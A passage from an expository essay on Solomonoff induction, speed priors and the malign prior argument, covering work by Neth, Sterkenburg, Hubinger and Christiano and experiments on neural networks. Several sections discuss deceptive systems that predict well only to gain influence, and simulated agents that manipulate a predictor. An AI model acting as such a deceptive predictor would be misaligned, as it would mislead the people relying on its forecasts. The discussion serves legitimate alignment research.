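| Steps to write n bits | Bound after 1,000 bits | Bound after 1,000,000 bits |
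|---|---|---|
| n | 110 | 120 |
| n² | 120 | 140 |
| 2^n | 1,100 | 1,000,100 |

The bound is no longer constant, but it grows very slowly if the number of steps is a fixed power of n. The bound in the last row is useless, because a predictor that always assigns probability one half would lose only 1,000 or 1,000,000 bits.

Filan, Leike and Hutter, in *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors*, prove a similar result for sources that involve chance. Their version of the speed prior learns to predict data from any probability measure that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Their prior is computable, but the known method takes doubly exponential time (for example, 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits when n = 10). They also prove that no method can compute their prior in polynomial time, so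 even this weaker ideal is impractical to compute.

### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't use their replies to its two best-known problems together. The first problem is that the prior isn't computable, and they reply that it has computable approximations. The second is that the forecasts depend on the choice of machine, and they reply that different universal priors converge as the data grow. Neth argues that the replies conflict because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

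Suppose two forecasters use the bounded method with a 40-bit limit, but on different universal machines. A pattern has a 35-bit program on the first machine and a 45-bit program on the second. Without the limit, the second forecaster could lose about ten bits more than the first before catching up. With the limit, the second forecaster can't use the 45-bit program. If none of its other programs predicts the pattern, it will keep giving each bit a probability near one half, while the first forecaster becomes almost certain of every bit.

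Raising the second forecaster's limit to 45 bits fixes this case, but only one of the pools will contain certain other patterns. The forecasters could keep raising their limits as the data arrive, but if they follow a computable schedule, each is still using a single computable predictor, so Putnam's argument still applies.

With the same data, more computing time brings an approximation closer to the universal prior of its own machine, but the universal priors of two machines can still disagree sharply about the next bit. More data brings the predictions of universal priors together, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for approximations to them.

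Both forecasters still converge to the true probabilities if both pools contain the true source. But relying on this requires assuming that the world's patterns are short and quick to compute on both machines. A universal method was appealing because it seemed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### Every computable method approximates some universal prior

Solomonoff described his theory in 1997 as a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, we can judge practical methods by how closely they approximate it. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method approximates the universal prior of some machine.

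To see why, take a foolish predictor Q that expects every run of equal bits to end, and becomes more confident of this as the run gets longer. We can build a universal machine around it:

- If the first input bit is 0, the machine uses the rest of the input to write random sequences with the probabilities that Q assigns.
- If the first bit is 1, the machine does nothing for a trillion steps, then behaves like an ordinary universal machine.

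With a total time limit below a trillion steps, only the first branch writes anything, so the approximation makes the same forecasts as Q. As the limit rises, the approximation approaches a universal prior. Q therefore counts as an early stage of Solomonoff induction, even though it gets worse at predicting a constant sequence as the sequence gets longer.

So calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff induction is uninformative unless the machine is already specified. Once we fix the machine, we can measure how far the method's forecasts are from the ideal and how much extra computing would improve them. Sterkenburg accepts that larger limits then give better approximations in a clear sense. But the choice of machine still needs a justification, which he thinks would resemble ordinary arguments for preferring some patterns to others. Without that justification, the advice to approximate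 the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

### Would simulated agents have any weight?

The malign prior argument depends on programs that compute the history of a whole world before they write anything useful. If the bounded predictor allows 10^15 steps per forecast, such a program could accumulate only 10^24 steps over a billion forecasts, far too few to simulate a planet's physics for billions of years. Until the program produced an answer, the predictor would treat each of its forecasts as a probability of one half. On predictable data, the program's weight would therefore halve with every forecast relative to that of an accurate program, and it would be negligible long before life appeared in the simulated world.

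The limit also rules out the intended model, which has to simulate our universe from its beginning. The forecasts would have to come from programs that use shortcuts, such as rules about how camera images usually change.

A speed prior is much less strict because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Suppose the intended model takes 10^120 steps to reach the camera's recordings, which reduces its weight by 399 bits. If the agents' program takes a thousand times as long, it loses 409 bits. The extra 10 bits would barely reduce the agents' 162-bit lead in the earlier balance sheet. Their program might take fewer steps than the intended model if they simulated only the parts of our universe that affect the camera. The speed prior protects the forecaster only if some program without agents runs faster and its code is not too much longer. Xu's program that simulates one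 person and a room is faster, but describing the person's brain alone could take millions of bits.

### Can agents understand a predictor they can't run?

As nostalgebraist objected, agents can't compute the universal prior that they can influence, and they have little influence on the practical predictors that they can study. Both points reflect a more general doubt that one candidate in a search can understand the whole search well enough to steer it, since a candidate that could would make the others nearly unnecessary.

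The reply is that understanding a process can take much less computation than carrying it out. A chess program can't work out everything its opponent might think about its own future plans, but it can play well while treating the moves far ahead as random. Suppose, too, that several people each get different measurements of a pyramid and have to find its volume. If they are all good at geometry and know what kinds of measurements the others have, each can work out, without simulating anyone's thoughts, who can solve the problem. Simulated agents might use similar reasoning to estimate which worlds and output rules have the most weight.

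These examples tolerate some error, whereas one wrong bit eliminates the agents' program. But until the forecaster acts on a forecast, the agents need to get only the data exactly right, and a rough understanding of the predictor may be enough to decide when to deviate. The reply therefore answers the claim that agents must run the predictor to manipulate it. It doesn't give them any weight in a predictor with a strict time limit, however well they understand it.

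The malign prior argument can also apply to computable predictors, since even a finite list of programs that always stop could include worlds with clever agents. It depends on whether those agents can predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains them. They couldn't if the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing time, but practical predictors are unlikely to be that efficient.

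Agents may also lack a motive to interfere with the prior. If everyone who uses such predictors lives in a computable world, the agents who interfere may themselves be victims of interference. Civilisations that reason the same way could conclude that they will either all interfere or all refrain, and would then prefer to refrain. This reasoning does not protect a forecaster who accepts the predictions uncritically and cannot interfere with anyone else.

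### Hubinger's doubts about speed penalties

AI safety researchers have considered speed penalties for a related reason. A system that predicts well only to gain influence has to work out its predictions and also work out that good predictions serve its purpose. An honest predictor can skip the second step, so a speed penalty might favour it.

Evan Hubinger raises three problems with this idea in *Musings on the Speed Prior*:

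- The deceptive system can work out once that it should predict well, then store the conclusion. Looking it up later takes very little time.
- A strong enough preference for speed favours a table that stores every past answer and can't handle new cases. The prior must therefore also favour short programs, and the honest system might be too long to benefit from its speed.
- A system may itself search for a good algorithm. The quickest search tends to find an algorithm that is easy to specify, not one that runs fast, so the penalty on the system may not affect the algorithm it ends up using.

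Speed penalties can also make predictions worse. In one of Hubinger's examples, balls bounce around in a box, and during training each ball meets only its near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions. With 1,000 balls, that is 499,500 pairs. A program that checks only neighbouring balls is much faster and equally accurate during training, but it fails once the balls mix. Training data that included collisions between balls from different parts of the box would help.

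The laws of fundamental physics seem to be short rather than fast to compute. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a page, but simulating quantum systems is hard, and there is no sign that nature works by our faster approximations. Brains may be different, since evolution favoured saving energy, which usually means doing less computation. A speed prior might therefore be better for predicting people than for predicting particles.

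Hubinger thinks a stronger preference for speed would probably improve safety overall, perhaps while reducing performance, but doubts that it would be enough by itself. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, written with Hubinger's guidance, warns that many arguments about speed priors lack formal proofs and may not apply directly to neural networks. The warning seems justified, because the arguments depend on how much longer the honest program is, which nobody has measured.

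### Choosing the machine at random

A forecaster could also try to make its choice of universal machine unpredictable. In Xu's estimate, agents gain 20 to 30 bits by aiming only at forecasters whose machines favour the agents' world. If the forecaster waits until the data are complete, then tosses coins to choose one of a billion machines, the data contain no trace of the result. The agents then can't use the data to tell which forecasters to ignore, so they lose those 20 to 30 bits.

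The agents keep the rest of the importance update, because they can still aim at important decisions. Some worlds will also be simple on whichever machine is chosen. If the agents start with a lead of 162 bits, they still have a lead of at least 132. Choosing the machine at random would matter only if their lead over their main competitor were already small.

Averaging over the billion machines wouldn't give the same protection as choosing one at random, because the average is itself the prior of a single universal machine, which the agents could target. But random choice can hurt a predictor with a limit on program length, because the chosen machine may need a program just over the limit to express the right hypothesis.

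*Malign Prior Arguments* lists an August 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* That position is easy to defend for civilisations that have to evolve inside a program, because a strict time limit excludes them, but harder to defend if a goal-directed reasoner can arise more quickly.

### Neural networks as approximations

Christiano thinks neural networks may have a similar problem. Drawing a program at random is a poor way to form beliefs, and a thoughtful reasoner can do better before seeing any data, for instance by considering only worlds in which it exists and its choices matter. If a short program leads to such a reasoner, that program may predict the data better than a direct description of the world. Christiano argues that neural networks also start from a broad but faulty implicit prior, so training may produce a goal-directed reasoner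 that makes good predictions for its own purposes. He would prefer to solve this by improving the original prior until no reasoner inside it can do better. He is unsure how serious the problem is in practice.

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that Transformers, the networks behind large language models, approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. One reason is that neural networks can in principle imitate any Turing machine. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed this for another type of network in 1992, and 1,058 artificial neurons are enough to imitate a universal machine. But such constructions may store an unlimited memory in the digits of a few numbers, which requires unlimited precision. They also don't show that training would find the necessary weights, and any comparison with the universal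 prior depends on what networks actually learn.

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, tested a more direct approach in 2024. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained several types of neural network to predict the output. In principle, this teaches a network the universal prior's forecasts. On the original toy machine, 9/26 (about 35%) of the outputs that begin with 0 continue with a 1. A network that minimises its average log loss on many such outputs learns to give a 1 that probability after a 0, without anyone calculating M.

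According to Young and Witbrock, the Transformers in this experiment often learned best on sequences no longer than those used in training, but were often the worst on longer ones. This may be partly because they used a separate code for each position and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. Young and Witbrock suggest that codes for relative positions might have helped.

They also cite experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues in which Transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but less well on tasks that need more powerful computation. They therefore consider a weaker hypothesis, that Transformers act like mixtures of machines simpler than Turing machines. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the source of the factor of 4^c mentioned earlier for a change of machine, is a later theoretical work on this kind of training.

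In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues studied which functions a network is more likely to represent before any training. They used fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next, to represent Boolean functions. A Boolean function gives a 0 or a 1 for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs, for example, have 128 combinations, so each function is a table of 128 bits and there are 2^128 possible functions.

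Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random and measured how often each function appeared. According to Sterkenburg, a function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures the function's complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by referring back to repeated parts. On this scale, a function that is 20 bits simpler is about a million times as likely to appear. The results were similar when the researchers drew the weights from a different distribution or used other complexity measures. If real data also tend to be simple in this sense, the bias could help explain why trained networks do well on new examples.

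*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the universal prior to statistical models with continuously adjustable parameters. The paper constructs a program that uses random bits to choose a small region of parameter values, writes some data using the values at its centre, then repeats this with a smaller region inside it. For any data, the probability that this program writes them is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability from averaging over all the parameter values. The universal prior includes this program, so for each model that meets the paper's conditions, the universal prior predicts nearly as well as the averaged model, with a total log loss higher by at most a constant. This doesn't show that a trained network predicts like the universal prior.

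Neither experiment tests for simulated agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues measured how well networks predict the outputs of random programs. Mingard and colleagues worked with short tables of zeros and ones, which are far too small to hold a world with inhabitants. An ordinary Transformer also performs a limited number of operations for each symbol it predicts, so it couldn't simulate billions of years of evolution before answering. If Christiano's concern applies to such a network, training would have to encode the goal-directed reasoner in its weights.

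Sterkenburg thinks the comparison with Solomonoff induction adds little to an explanation of why networks work, because Lempel–Ziv compression is one computable method among many and every predictor favours data that are simple by some measure. He would rather ask which data suit a network's particular bias. Christiano finds the ideal useful because it shows how a predictor with a faulty prior could come to rely on a better reasoner inside one of its hypotheses. The experiments support Sterkenburg's emphasis on particular biases, but they aren't evidence against Christiano's concern, since they were not designed to detect such a reasoner.
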